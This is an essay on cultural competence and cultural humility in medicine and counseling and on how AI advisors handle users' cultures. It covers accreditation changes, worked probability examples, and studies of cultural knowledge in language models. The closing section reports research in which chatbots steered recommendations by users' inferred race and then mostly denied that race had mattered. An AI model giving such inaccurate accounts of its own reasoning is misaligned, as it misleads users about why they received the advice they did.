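# Cultural competence and cultural humility in medicine and counseling, and their lessons for AI advisors

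## From cultural competence to cultural humility in medicine and counseling

Cultural competence is the knowledge, attitudes and skills that let a practitioner or an institution work well with people of other cultures. Starting in the 1980s, American programs in medicine, counseling and social work tried to teach it to trainees. In 1998, two physicians in California proposed cultural humility, a lasting commitment to self-criticism, to reducing imbalances of power between practitioner and client, and to learning from each client what culture means to them. Under cultural safety, a related standard from New Zealand nursing, the people who receive care judge whether it respects them.

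A doctor or counselor who meets someone from an unfamiliar background can study that background beforehand, ask the person about it, or do some of each. Studying can leave the practitioner with a stereotype, but one who asks without studying may not know enough to make sense of the answer.

### Why competence arose

Cultural competence began as a response to unequal care. *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989), written for American agencies that served children with severe emotional disturbances, summarized what researchers then knew about how these children fared by race. A Black adolescent with such a disturbance was likely to end up in the juvenile justice system when a white one would have gone to treatment. Native American children were likely to go untreated or be placed far from their families and tribes. Hispanic children were assessed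 in a language not their own, and most Asian children never came to the system's attention. On entering mental health care, Black youth were more often diagnosed with schizophrenia or character disorder than white youth, and less often with depression. Such figures alone cannot separate biased diagnosis from differences in who reaches care and when, but assessing a child in the wrong language is clearly a failure of care.

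Critics also attacked the therapies themselves. Sue, Arredondo and McDavis (1992), in *Multicultural Counseling Competencies and Standards*, argued that white middle-class values pervaded the research counselors relied on. They described models that researchers had applied to minorities. One treated minorities as inherently pathological and another as genetically deficient. A third, the "culturally deprived" model, came from well-meaning white social scientists who wanted to get away from the genetic model but ended up blaming culture instead. Cross and colleagues described a more everyday version of the problem, in which evaluators marked people down for lacking traits that mainstream Americans prize, such as punctuality and independence. Davis, DeBlaere and colleagues (2018), in *The Multicultural Orientation Framework*, still describe the main theories of psychotherapy as products of a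 Eurocentric, patriarchal and middle- to upper-class setting, so a client from outside that setting may not share the therapist's idea of health.

The founders of the competence movement rejected the idea of treating everybody the same. Sue and colleagues called the view that "people are people" ethnocentric, because in practice "the same" meant the way counselors already treated white clients. Cross and colleagues called this approach "cultural blindness" and placed it third from the bottom on a six-stage scale from cultural destructiveness to cultural proficiency.

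### The definitions of 1989 and 1992

Cross and colleagues defined cultural competence as "congruent behaviors, attitudes, and policies" that together allow a service system, an agency or a group of professionals to work well across cultures. Because the definition includes policies, a Spanish-speaking therapist does not make a clinic competent if the clinic conducts its intake interviews only in English. In their account, a competent system values diversity, assesses its own culture, stays alert to what happens when cultures meet, builds cultural knowledge into the institution, and adapts its services. They had four American groups in mind (African Americans, Asian Americans, Hispanic Americans and Native Americans), though they thought the model would apply more widely. The model spread well beyond children's services. Thirteen years later, Focal Point's *Reflecting on Cultural Competence*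 (2002) credited the monograph with making the term part of the ordinary vocabulary of mental health and human services.

Counseling produced the more detailed scheme. Sue and colleagues wrote it on behalf of the Association for Multicultural Counseling and Development, which approved their document in April 1991. They wanted the whole profession to adopt it for accreditation. They started from three characteristics of a culturally skilled counselor and divided each into beliefs and attitudes, knowledge, and skills, making a grid of nine cells with 31 competencies. Trainers usually shorten the scheme to "awareness, knowledge and skills". The table paraphrases one competency from each cell.

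| The counselor... | Beliefs and attitudes | Knowledge | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| is aware of his or her own assumptions, values and biases | recognizes the limits of his or her expertise | knows how racism and stereotyping affect him or her personally | seeks advice or training, or refers the client to someone better qualified |
| understands the client's worldview | is aware of his or her own stereotypes about other groups | has specific information about the group he or she is working with | spends time with minority people outside the counseling room |
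| develops suitable interventions | respects indigenous ways of helping | knows where assessment tests may be biased | works in the client's language, or finds a translator or bilingual counselor |

Nine of the 31 competencies concern counselors' understanding of themselves, and only a handful call for facts about particular groups. Critics nevertheless later described competence as if it consisted only of such facts. Sue and colleagues also pointed out that belonging to a group does not make someone competent to counsel its members, just as growing up in a family does not make someone a competent family counselor.

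### The objection of 1998

In a short guest editorial, *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence* (1998), Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García criticized what "competence" means to doctors. Medical students master a body of material, pass an exam, and are then considered competent in it. Tervalon and Murray-García feared that teaching about culture would take the same form, as "mastery of a finite body of knowledge" with an endpoint that a school could certify.

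Their main illustration is a case from their own experience. An African American nurse was caring for a middle-aged Latina patient a few hours after the patient's surgery. A Latino physician heard the patient moaning and remarked that she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed this, telling him that she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine at nursing school and "knew" that Hispanic patients over-express their pain. The physician had a hard time changing her mind.

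One anecdote can't show how often courses have this effect, but the mechanism in this one is plain. The course had given the nurse a generalization, and she used it to dismiss both the best evidence she had, the patient's moaning, and the opinion of a colleague who might have known better. (Tervalon and Murray-García add "albeit not necessarily", since being Latino did not make him an authority on this patient.) Without the course, she might have believed what she heard. Cross and colleagues had warned nine years earlier that professionals who learn about a culture tend "to simply replace old stereotypes with new ones". The anthropologists Arthur Kleinman and Peter Benson later made a similar criticism of trait lists, the sets of beliefs and behaviors that some training materials ascribe to every member of an ethnic group.

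Tervalon and Murray-García also argued that ignorance of other cultures is not the main cause of unequal care. They cited a study of a university emergency department in which Latino patients were half as likely as white patients to receive painkillers for the same kind of broken bone, regardless of language or insurance. A follow-up at the same institution found that physicians rated Latino and white patients' pain similarly. This suggests that the doctors had not misjudged how much the injuries hurt, so a lecture on Latino attitudes to pain would hardly have helped. The nurse misread her patient because of a belief about the group, whereas these doctors seem to have read their patients correctly and treated them unequally anyway. Tervalon and Murray-García attributed such disparities to practitioners' attitudes and to racism, but this was an inference, since the fracture studies recorded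 prescriptions and pain ratings and did not measure attitudes.

Tervalon and Murray-García proposed replacing the goal of mastery with cultural humility, which consists of three commitments. The first is to lifelong self-evaluation and self-critique, which they thought schools could foster with small-group discussion, personal journals and videotapes of trainees' own consultations. The second is to redressing the imbalance of power between practitioner and patient. In one study they cited, physicians asked over 90 percent of the questions in a consultation. An interviewer who gives up some of that control lets the patient say how much culture has to do with the problem, which may be very little. They borrowed an example from the psychologist Charles Ridley of a man who is Mexican American, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles.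 Only he can explain how those roles combine and which of them bear on his illness. The third commitment is to non-paternalistic partnership with communities. Tervalon and Murray-García also asked hospitals and medical schools to examine themselves in the same way as their trainees.

Tervalon and Murray-García still wanted trainees to learn as much as they could about the communities they served, while remaining ready to drop any of it when it did not fit the patient in the room. They called increasing trainees' knowledge of health beliefs and practices "critically important" and gave the example of coining, a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves linear marks on the skin. A clinician who has never heard of coining may see those marks on a Cambodian child and conclude that the parents beat him. The clinician could ask the parents, but would have little reason to believe their answer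 and might wrongly accuse them of child abuse. Clinicians can therefore go wrong by not knowing a generalization as well as by trusting one too far, as the nurse did.

The objection that competence implies an endpoint was not very fair to the texts it seemed to be aimed at. Sue and colleagues had already quoted, with approval, the statement that becoming culturally skilled is a process that "never reaches an end point", and Cross and colleagues had called competence a developmental process. Tervalon and Murray-García began by redefining competence as a lifelong process, and only then suggested that "humility" was perhaps the better name for it. The objection is more convincing as a criticism of what schools do with a list of competencies, because they can easily turn it into a syllabus and then a test.

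Twenty years later, Davis and colleagues still thought the word "competence" did harm. They argued that it implies therapists can finish learning, and that it can make them worry about how they are coming across when they should be attending to the client. They also saw a practical problem with the competency approach, which often takes one identity at a time. They asked how a trainee would become competent with a queer Latina woman who came to the United States for an engineering degree and has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis. No program could teach every such combination, and understanding each identity separately is not enough to understand them together.

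### Why "replaced" is only partly true

Cultural humility has become more common in the literature, but it has not replaced cultural competence. Gottlieb (2020), in *The Case for a Cultural Humility Framework in Social Work Practice*, counted 43 peer-reviewed articles on cultural humility in a psychology database, 35 of them from the previous five years. Gottlieb favors humility but presents it as an additional framework, and expects competence to remain "necessary and relevant" for years. The 2015 standards of the National Association of Social Workers, which Gottlieb quotes, keep cultural competence as the title and list cultural humility among its requirements. Davis and colleagues propose talking about a therapist's "orientation", with humility as its central virtue, and they also describe this as complementing the language of competence.

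The remaining disagreement is over how much authority the practitioner should keep. Gottlieb goes further than Tervalon and Murray-García, holding that no amount of knowledge or experience makes a practitioner more fit to decide what is right for anyone else. That is a reasonable warning to social workers who run other people's lives for them, but it is much harder to accept as a general rule for medicine, since patients consult doctors partly because doctors know things about treatment that patients don't. Most of those who want to combine cultural competence and humility take a more modest position, in which practitioners use their knowledge to choose what to ask and the client's answers can overrule that knowledge.

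### What US accreditors now require

American law and politics have since unsettled the official wording. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits MD programs, has an element titled "Structural Competence, Cultural Competence, and Health Inequities" in its rules for the 2026–27 academic year (*Functions and Structure of a Medical School*, 2025). Under this element, schools must teach the basic principles of culturally competent care, the different ways people perceive illness and respond to treatment, and the importance of health care disparities. They must also give students the chance to learn to recognize and address their own biases.

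That element disappears on July 1, 2027. Its replacement, in the LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), requires students to show "ethical and culturally sensitive behavior" toward patients of differing backgrounds, and puts this requirement under professionalism. The proposal that the LCME (2025) released for comment in October 2025 used only the phrase "ethical behavior"; the LCME added "culturally sensitive" before approving the final text in February 2026. Its July 2026 draft for 2028–29 keeps the added words.

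The new rules drop the phrase "health inequities" but still require instruction in "the factors that contribute to disparate health outcomes". HealthDay's *Medical Schools No Longer Required to Teach Health Inequities* (2026) made the change sound more complete than it is by reporting that future doctors might no longer have to learn how social and economic factors affect health. The clearer loss is the requirement about bias. The relevant rule no longer mentions it, though students must still learn to recognize the limits of their own knowledge and attitudes, and a school can teach cultural humility under that heading.

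A different body, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), sets the requirements for hospital training after medical school, and for a time it officially used the term "cultural humility". Wecksell and colleagues (2025) noted in *New US State Laws Conflict With ACGME Common Program Requirements* that the July 2023 residency rules required doctors in training to demonstrate competence in "cultural humility". Tervalon and Murray-García, who contrasted humility with competence, might have found that wording odd. The ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced the term with "cultural awareness". The rules also require residents to show respect and responsiveness to "heterogeneous" patient populations, where the 2023 version had "diverse". In September, the ACGME published a tracked-changes draft (2026) of a broader revision,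 which is still pending.

The pressure came from laws against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. Wecksell and colleagues counted 87 bills in state legislatures and Congress, 14 of which had become law, and described residency programs at public institutions that could not obey both the law and their accreditor. On May 9, 2025, the ACGME (2025) suspended enforcement of its diversity requirements because institutions doubted that they could lawfully comply. Ten days later the LCME (2025) abolished its element on diversity programs and partnerships, citing conflict with state laws and the need for a single set of expectations for all schools. The College Fix, a conservative campus news site, quoted an email in which the ACGME attributed the retirement of its DEI requirements to federal directives. Neither accreditor has said that it removed "cultural competence" or "cultural humility"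 from its rules because of this pressure, though the timing makes that explanation likely.

These laws restrict training in cultural humility more than teaching about particular groups. Iowa's, which took effect in July 2025, bars public universities from promoting as their official position contested views on implicit bias, systemic oppression and racial privilege, but exempts academic course instruction. A mandatory session in which residents examine their own unintentional racism, as Tervalon and Murray-García recommended, comes much closer to promoting such views than a lecture on coining, which involves none of them. The accreditors' changes affect only the training of doctors. State boards license practitioners under their own rules, and counseling and psychology have their own accreditors.

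### The same choice for AI advisors

The LCME's new curriculum also adds instruction in the appropriate use of artificial intelligence in diagnosis and patient care. Many patients already consult AI advisors, which are AI systems, usually chatbots built on large language models, that people turn to with personal, medical or moral questions. Their developers face the choice that medical schools faced. They can have an AI advisor apply what it has absorbed about a group to anyone who seems to belong to it, which repeats the nurse's mistake, or they can have it ask the person and treat its generalizations as tentative. An AI advisor's task is in some ways harder than a clinician's. Cross and colleagues wrote with four American groups in mind, while an AI advisor has users in nearly every country. It often works from text alone, so it can't hear a person moaning in pain, and no colleague is at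 the bedside to object. It also often has no history with the user, whereas a family doctor may have known a patient for years. One advantage is that its training data probably covers coining and many other practices that no medical school has time to teach.

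## What knowledge about a group says about one person

Most of what anyone can teach a nurse or a language model about culture describes groups, but a practitioner advises one person at a time. The crudest form of this teaching is the trait list, which leaves out the difference between the two. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, gave the example "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't." They pointed out that millions of Chinese are vegetarians or Muslims who don't eat pork, and that some Jews, including one of the two writers, love it.

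### How a lesson becomes a stereotype

In October 2017, a list of cultural traits in a nursing textbook became notorious. Pearson's *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning* had a page on "Cultural Differences in Response to Pain", with entries for Arabs and Muslims, Asians, Blacks, Jews, Hispanics and Native Americans. *People Are Freaking Out Over 'Racist' Theories In Nursing Textbook* (2017) noted that the page opened with the principle that "nurses must approach each client with cultural competence". An AFP report in the Jamaica Observer (2017) quoted the page's claims that Jews "may be vocal and demand assistance" and that Blacks "often report higher pain intensity than other cultures". *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2018), in Harper's, reprinted more of the page, including an entry stating that Filipinos might refuse painkillers because they saw pain as God's will.

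Pearson withdrew the page within days of a critical Facebook post by a user named Onyx Moore. Tim Bozik, the company's head of product development, apologized for having "reinforced a number of stereotypes" while trying to help students. But in a statement to Mic, printed in full in its article *Pearson issues apology for publishing racist theories about treating pain*, Pearson maintained that cultural attitudes to pain were an important topic and that it had presented them inappropriately.

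The page's content was also a problem, not just its presentation. A statement that Jewish patients may be vocal is true of patients of any background, so a nurse learns something from it only if she knows how much more often Jewish patients are vocal than other patients are. None of the entries that the press quoted gave a frequency. Moore also asked what a nurse should do when "a Black Jew" comes in. According to the page, Blacks believe that suffering is inevitable and Jews believe that others must share and validate their pain, and a nurse can't use those two entries to make a prediction about someone who is both.

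A belief about a group is most dangerous when it gives the practitioner a reason to stop listening to the patient. The entry on Black patients could therefore do the most harm, because it gives a nurse a reason to assume a Black patient is in less pain than they report, much as the nurse in Tervalon and Murray-García's editorial did with her Latina patient. According to the entry on Chinese patients, which is also a generalization, they might not ask for medication because they don't want to take the nurse away from a more important task. A nurse who believed this would probably offer them the medication.

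Trainers knew about this danger well before 2017, and their efforts to avoid it often failed. Jenks (2011), in *From "Lists of Traits" to "Open-Mindedness"*, observed eight workshops, training sessions and conferences in Southern California in 2005 and 2006. At nearly every training session, the instructors distinguished a stereotype, which they called an ending point, from a generalization, which they called a starting point for questions. One trainer illustrated this with a woman in the audience whose family was Mexican. Someone who stereotyped her would think "Mexicans have large families" and not invite her to dinner for lack of room, while someone who generalized would think the same thing but ask her about it. When the trainer asked, the woman said she had three brothers and three sisters, all with children, and the room burst out laughing. The audience was supposed to learn to ask,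 but it could just as easily have learned that the generalization was right.

The same audience took home handouts on "Asians", "Middle-Easterners" and other groups, each with a warning at the bottom not to stereotype patients. Another workshop spent two hours on arguments against stereotyping and ended with a quiz game. One question was why Asian cultures resist surgery, and the expected answer was that they believe in leaving the body intact. Part of the reason is that trainers often had only an hour or two to cover the whole subject, and one consultant told of clients who wanted two or three pages of dos and don'ts for every cultural group. Medical students also expect categories. One compared them to the short list of possible causes of chest pain that a doctor keeps in mind so as not to miss one. When training takes this form, students will probably remember the list and forget the warning.

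### The anthropologists' objections

Anthropologists think the trait list rests on a wrong idea of culture. Kleinman and Benson objected that medicine equates culture with ethnicity, nationality and language, and so assumes that Mexican patients, for example, share a fixed set of beliefs about illness. They argued that people within one ethnic group differ by age, gender, class, religion, politics and personality. Jenks saw a small example of this at a course for medical interpreters, where three interpreters from Mexico all listed *mal de ojo*, the evil eye, as a traditional illness but could not agree on a definition. A colleague from Spain added that in some parts of Spain only a person with bad intentions can cause it, whereas in Mexico a well-meaning admirer can make a baby sick.

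*Exploring the implicit meanings of 'cultural diversity'* analyzed 52 articles on medical education, one of which made the stronger claim that there is more variation within ethnic groups than across them. Group averages can still differ a good deal, as the average heights of men and women do in many populations, even though individual heights overlap. The variation within groups is a reason to distrust a prediction about one patient, but it doesn't settle whether the average is worth knowing.

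Cultures also change, and people use their norms differently in different places. The Norwegian therapists in *Clinicians' assumptions about Sami culture and experience providing mental health services* assumed that Sami patients, who belong to an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, do not talk about mental illness. Yet some of these therapists reported that their Sami patients did talk about it. A few patients would say that "the Sami do not talk about" a subject and then talk about it. The norm may help herders and fishers who have to fend for themselves on the tundra or at sea, but patients can recognize it and still set it aside in a therapist's office.

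In Kleinman and Benson's best-known case, a pediatrician in California asked a medical anthropologist for help with a Mexican man who was HIV positive. His wife had died of AIDS a year earlier, and he was not regularly bringing their four-year-old son, who was also HIV positive, to the clinic. The clinicians assumed that, as a Mexican, he understood the disease in a radically different way. In fact he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, largely because of a local nonprofit that supported Mexican-American patients. He was a very badly paid bus driver who often worked late-night shifts, and he had no time to bring the boy in as often as the doctors wanted.

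Kleinman and Benson picked this case to make a point, so it can't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show why they are hard to notice. An explanation based on Mexican beliefs fit the missed appointments as well as one based on night shifts, and the clinicians had stopped at the explanation their training suggested. Teaching the father about HIV would have changed nothing, but different clinic hours might have helped.

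By the time of Jenks's fieldwork, many trainers had moved from trait lists to "open-mindedness", telling students to treat every patient as an individual with his or her own beliefs. Jenks also feared that this only moved the traits from the group to the individual, and that students still did not learn to look at pay, housing or discrimination. An open-minded doctor could have asked the bus driver respectfully about his beliefs and never found out about his shifts.

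### The case for knowing about groups anyway

When Kleinman and Benson's article went around an email list for specialists, a medical anthropologist in Switzerland thought they had built "a bit of a straw man", since most people in the field had already abandoned the static idea of culture. An anthropologist in California replied that plenty of "cookbook" training was still going on. Jenks's handouts and quiz game suggest that the Californian was right about how people were being trained, even if the best trainers no longer saw culture as static.

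The psychologist Stanley Sue (not Derald Wing Sue, who led the work on the 1992 counseling competencies) made a similar defense. In *The Case for Cultural Competency in Psychotherapeutic Interventions*, Sue, Zane and colleagues (2009) reviewed a long dispute over the competencies, which critics had called inadvertently racist for implying that members of a group behave alike. They answered that most advocates recognize differences within groups, such as those between Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban Americans, and differences in how far each person has taken up mainstream American ways. One critic, C. H. Patterson, held that a good therapeutic relationship works across cultures and recommended client-centered therapy as a universal system. Stanley Sue and his coauthors replied, much as Derald Wing Sue and his colleagues had in 1992, that supposedly universal methods are usually Western ones.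 Most of these methods rely heavily on talking, which had interfered with thinking among people of East Asian ancestry in research the paper cited.

Group knowledge is most useful as a source of questions. Stuart (2004), in *Twelve Practical Suggestions for Achieving Multicultural Competence*, conceded that multicultural research often strengthens the stereotypes it is meant to prevent, and recommended using it to decide what to ask. A clinician who has never heard of coining, for instance, won't think to ask about it. Doctors who worry too much about stereotyping may not ask at all. In *Cultural competency training of GP Registrars*, doctors who supervised trainees in Western Sydney mostly preferred to approach culture through the individual patient, partly to avoid stereotyping, but their fear of stereotyping sometimes kept them from exploring cultural differences.

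There is some evidence that ignoring groups hurts the relationship with the client. Dune, Caputi and Walker (2018), in *A systematic review of mental health care workers' constructions*, reviewed 38 studies of 5,870 mental health workers. They concluded that the working alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy) was most at risk when practitioners combined low cultural competence with "racial and ethnic blindness". The evidence is poor, though, as they rated all 27 studies that used quantitative or mixed methods, mostly surveys, as weak.

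A second-year medical student whom Jenks interviewed argued that a stereotype might be wrong for 5% of a group but would be "dead on" for the other 95%, and that a doctor who didn't know it would be wrong every time. A participant in *Culturally Competent Practice*, a study of clinical psychologists and students in the Netherlands, took the opposite view, that practitioners can learn nothing about an individual from "the big groups". Neither view is right in general, because how much a practitioner can learn about a person from their group depends on how common the trait is in the group, how common it is elsewhere, and what else the practitioner can find out.

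### Dynamic sizing, with numbers

In 1998 Stanley Sue proposed that a culturally competent therapist has three characteristics. The first is culture-specific knowledge and skill. The second is "scientific mindedness", which means forming hypotheses about a client and testing them. The third is dynamic sizing, the skill of judging when to generalize from a group and when to treat the person as an individual. A scientifically minded clinician could have started with the same guess about the bus driver as his doctors did, but she would have tested it by asking him what he knew about HIV, and dropped it when he turned out to know nearly everything.

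Sue and colleagues admitted in 2009 that models of this kind are hard to test because the processes they describe are hard to specify. The instruction to "be flexible" is also vague, but arithmetic can make it more definite.

In an invented example, 60% of patients in group A and 30% in group B want relatives in the room when a doctor gives them a serious diagnosis. A doctor who assumes this of everyone in A is wrong for 40% of them. If the doctor asks instead, suppose that nine in ten patients answer truthfully, whatever their group or preference. Of 100 patients in A, 60 want their relatives there, and 54 of those say yes. Of the 40 who don't, 4 also say yes. So 54 of the 58 yeses are true, or 93%. The same calculation for B gives 27 true yeses out of 34, or 79%.

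| Chance that the patient wants relatives present | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doctor asks | 60% | 30% |
| After a "yes" | 93% | 79% |
| After a "no" | 14% | 5% |

A yes narrows the gap between the groups from 30 points to 14, and a second yes, if it were independent of the first, would narrow it to about 2. The gap shrinks because a yes multiplies the odds by nine in either group, so the answer soon outweighs the starting point. A doctor who does what the patient asks for will be wrong one time in ten in both groups, and knowing the group would not change her decision.

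Group membership could outweigh the patient's own answer only if almost everyone in the group shared the preference. At the medical student's figure of 95%, a patient who says no still has a 68% chance of wanting relatives present, so the doctor would be wise to check again. But 95% is a very strong claim about what any ethnic group believes, and the student gave no evidence for it.

The example also assumes that both groups answer equally frankly. If 40% of the patients in A who would rather be alone said yes out of politeness, a yes from that group would be right only 77% of the time. Here, knowledge about the group helps the doctor decide how to ask the question and how far to trust the answer. The textbook's entry on Chinese patients could have been used this way, since a patient who doesn't want to bother the nurse may well say no when she asks if he needs anything.

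### What AI systems know about cultures

To reason this way, an AI advisor would need figures like the 60% and the 30%. Researchers have mostly tested models on simpler things. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on everyday knowledge, with questions such as when people in a region have dinner or what snack schoolchildren most often eat. Local people supplied the answers for more than 30 pairs of language and place. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model that the organizers included for comparison, averaged 59.5% on the short-answer questions for newly added places, level with the top-ranked team. It scored 85% on Singapore in English, 43% on Morocco in English and 31% on Morocco in Arabic. The organizers counted only exact matches after normalizing word forms, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable but worded differently.

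*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) found another kind of unevenness in 30 small and mid-sized models with downloadable weights. The models did well on history, geography and mathematics but much worse on celebrities, music, films and news. Their accuracy on the same question also varied with the language it was asked in.

Scores like these may not measure anything an advisor needs. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes several cultural benchmarks for relying on trivia and on generic sentences. One question asks which of two Korean high schools is harder to get into, and another asks why an Indian rocket failed to carry its satellite. Many Koreans and Indians could not answer them. Another asks what utensils the Chinese usually use, which tests the same kind of generalization found in trait lists. The SemEval multiple-choice questions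 have a related weakness. The correct option is the one that most local respondents chose, and the newly added places had only about five respondents each. A model could get full marks by learning the majority answer for every country without learning how large each majority is.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that culture is something people do with one another and that most written "cultural facts" come from people commenting on how a group behaves. A model that learns from such comments learns stereotypes about the group.

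A study of everyday norms lends this some support. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviors were in 10 situations each. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in every society. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey averages, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the older GPT-5 on both measures.

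The models did best on behaviors that respondents often called vulgar, such as kissing and flirting, and worst on behaviors such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over such vulgar behaviors, as *Culture is Not Trivia* would predict, but they did not test this explanation. Asking in the local language helped only a little. None of the four models picked up the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

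These models made societies look too similar, whereas a trait list exaggerates the differences between groups. A trait list also exaggerates how much the members of a group agree. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) looked for that error using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. The method needs no answer key. It correlates each respondent's survey answers with everyone else's and calculates how much of the variation a single shared pattern explains. If the pattern explains a lot, the group has something like a common view, and respondents close to the pattern count for more in estimating that view.

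Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to World Values Survey answers from 10 countries in 12 subject areas, and then to answers from 10 models. They prompted each model in six ways to respond as people in a given country would. On religious values, the models' shared answer matched the human one on at least 80% of questions, but the shared pattern explained about 17 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but they matched the human answer less than half the time. On happiness, the models agreed with one another less than people did, and far less in the five less ethnically diverse countries.

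This comes closer than a quiz to what an advisor needs, but agreement among models is an odd substitute for agreement among people. Most of the ten were open-weight models, several from the same families, and the researchers had turned off the randomness in their answers, so the answers would probably have been similar whatever the models had learned about Peru or Japan. The result is good evidence that someone who consulted several models would get too uniform a picture of a country's religious values, but weaker evidence about how any one model would answer if asked what share of Peruvians hold a particular belief.

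Errors about groups matter much less when an advisor asks the patient. Suppose a model had the percentages in the invented example backwards, with 30% for A and 60% for B. Before asking, it would assume that patients in A want to be alone and would be wrong about most of them. After a yes from a patient in A, it would put the chance at 79% when the true figure is 93%, but it would give the same advice at either figure.

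An AI advisor would, however, have to accept the user's answer. *The Culture Within* (2026) introduces a test of whether models can distinguish true statements of local norms from false ones, using 9,261 scenarios in 75 countries, some of which include a true statement and others a false one. This ability is useful when a user makes a false claim about a country. But a user in Cairo who writes that her own family does things differently has made no claim about Egypt, so general information about Egypt gives a model very little reason to correct her.

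## How AI systems guess a user's culture

People rarely begin by describing their culture to an AI advisor, but the answer can still depend on that culture. A language model chooses each word of its reply based on the whole conversation so far, and nothing in the text separates the request from other details the user reveals. If a student asks for a list of colleges and mentions a volunteer job, the job can change the list.

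An AI advisor can stereotype a user by applying a belief about a group to someone who has given no sign that it fits them. It can also ignore what the user has shown, for example by recommending a pill at noon to someone who has just mentioned fasting. The nurse who dismissed her Latina patient's moaning made both errors at once. A model that gave everyone the same answer would never stereotype but would constantly ignore what users had shown, so a test for only one of these errors is easy to pass.

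Guessing a person's group also adds uncertainty. In the invented example of two groups of patients, 60% of group A and 30% of group B want relatives in the room. Suppose the doctor knows only a patient's name, and that 80% of people with that name belong to A and the rest to B. The chance that this patient wants relatives present is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. A doctor who assumed that everyone with that name belongs to A and wants relatives present would be wrong about what nearly half of these patients want.

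### What a cue does to the answer

For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven chatbots about 120,000 synthetic requests asking which American universities to apply to or which neighborhoods to live in. Some requests gave no hint of the user's race. Others used grammar from a racial dialect ("I be in school"), or mentioned sports, clubs, jobs or hobbies that the models had listed as stereotypical of a race. The rest ended with a statement such as "Keep in mind that I am Black." The researchers then looked up the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race. The table gives the average shares, in percent, for the neighborhoods that GPT-4o recommended in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago.

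| User's race | No cue | Dialect | Associated interests | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Black | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Hispanic | 35.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| Asian | 10.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

The last column is the easiest to defend, since someone who writes "keep in mind that I am Black" is presumably asking the model to take that into account. The results can still be crude. Llama 3.1 70B suggested neighborhoods to Black users who stated their race, but these were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's suggestions covered more than half. Llama apparently kept suggesting the same few well-known Black neighborhoods to these users.

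The third column is more troubling because these users said nothing about race, but it doesn't show that the model inferred their race. If a hobby is popular in a mostly Black neighborhood, a model could recommend that neighborhood because of the hobby, and a white user with the same hobby might be glad of the suggestion. The experiment can't distinguish this from an inference about the user's race. In either case, users get advice that leans toward their presumed race, even if they don't belong to that race.

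The models suggested much the same neighborhoods to white users whether or not they mentioned their race, so the default answer, which a model gives when it has no information about the user, already suited them about as well as a tailored one. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that removing every cue from a request removes the stereotypes but leaves an answer that favors one group. This is partly because white students are the majority at most American universities, and any generic list will reflect that. But unlike a white student who wants to study among other white students, a Hispanic student who wants to study among other Hispanic students still has to say so.

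Dialect hardly changed which places the models recommended, but it did seem to change how the models described them. Among users who had given the same range of transport needs, the models said more about subways and buses to those writing in a Black dialect, and more about access by car to those writing in an Asian American one. Kantharuban and colleagues found these differences by ranking the words most associated with each group. This method produces a top twenty even if the groups don't differ, so some of the contrasts are probably chance. Other work found larger effects. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect and explicit statements affected answers more than names or earlier conversations did. Kantharuban and colleagues had changed mostly grammar, and they allow that a fuller version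 of a dialect might have had more effect.

Users often give their names without thinking of them as a cultural cue. A name can reach a model in a CV the user wants checked, or through a memory feature that stores facts from earlier chats. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested 900 names from 30 cultures. They separated the effect of a name from the model's default bias, meaning the cultures it brings up when no name is given. Without that comparison, a model that suggested sushi to everyone would seem to be stereotyping its Japanese users. They found significant assumptions about users' identity across multiple cultures. Some of the names are common in several countries, so a model can easily pick the wrong country. Even if it picks the right one, it can be wrong about the person, who may have taken the name by marriage or have no interest in the customs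 associated with it.

### Personalization that the user cannot see

After each set of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues had the user ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The model had to answer yes or no. When non-white users had stated their race, the models usually said yes. When users had revealed their race only through dialect or interests, the models said yes at most 7.7% of the time.

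Many of the denials were false, at least on average. When GPT-4o told Black users that race had played no part, the neighborhoods it had recommended were 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who had given no cue. When it said race had mattered, the figure was 35.6%, so its answers were still somewhat informative. For Black users asking GPT-4o Mini about universities, however, the denials were accurate on average, since the shares were 11.18% after a denial and 11.17% with no cue.

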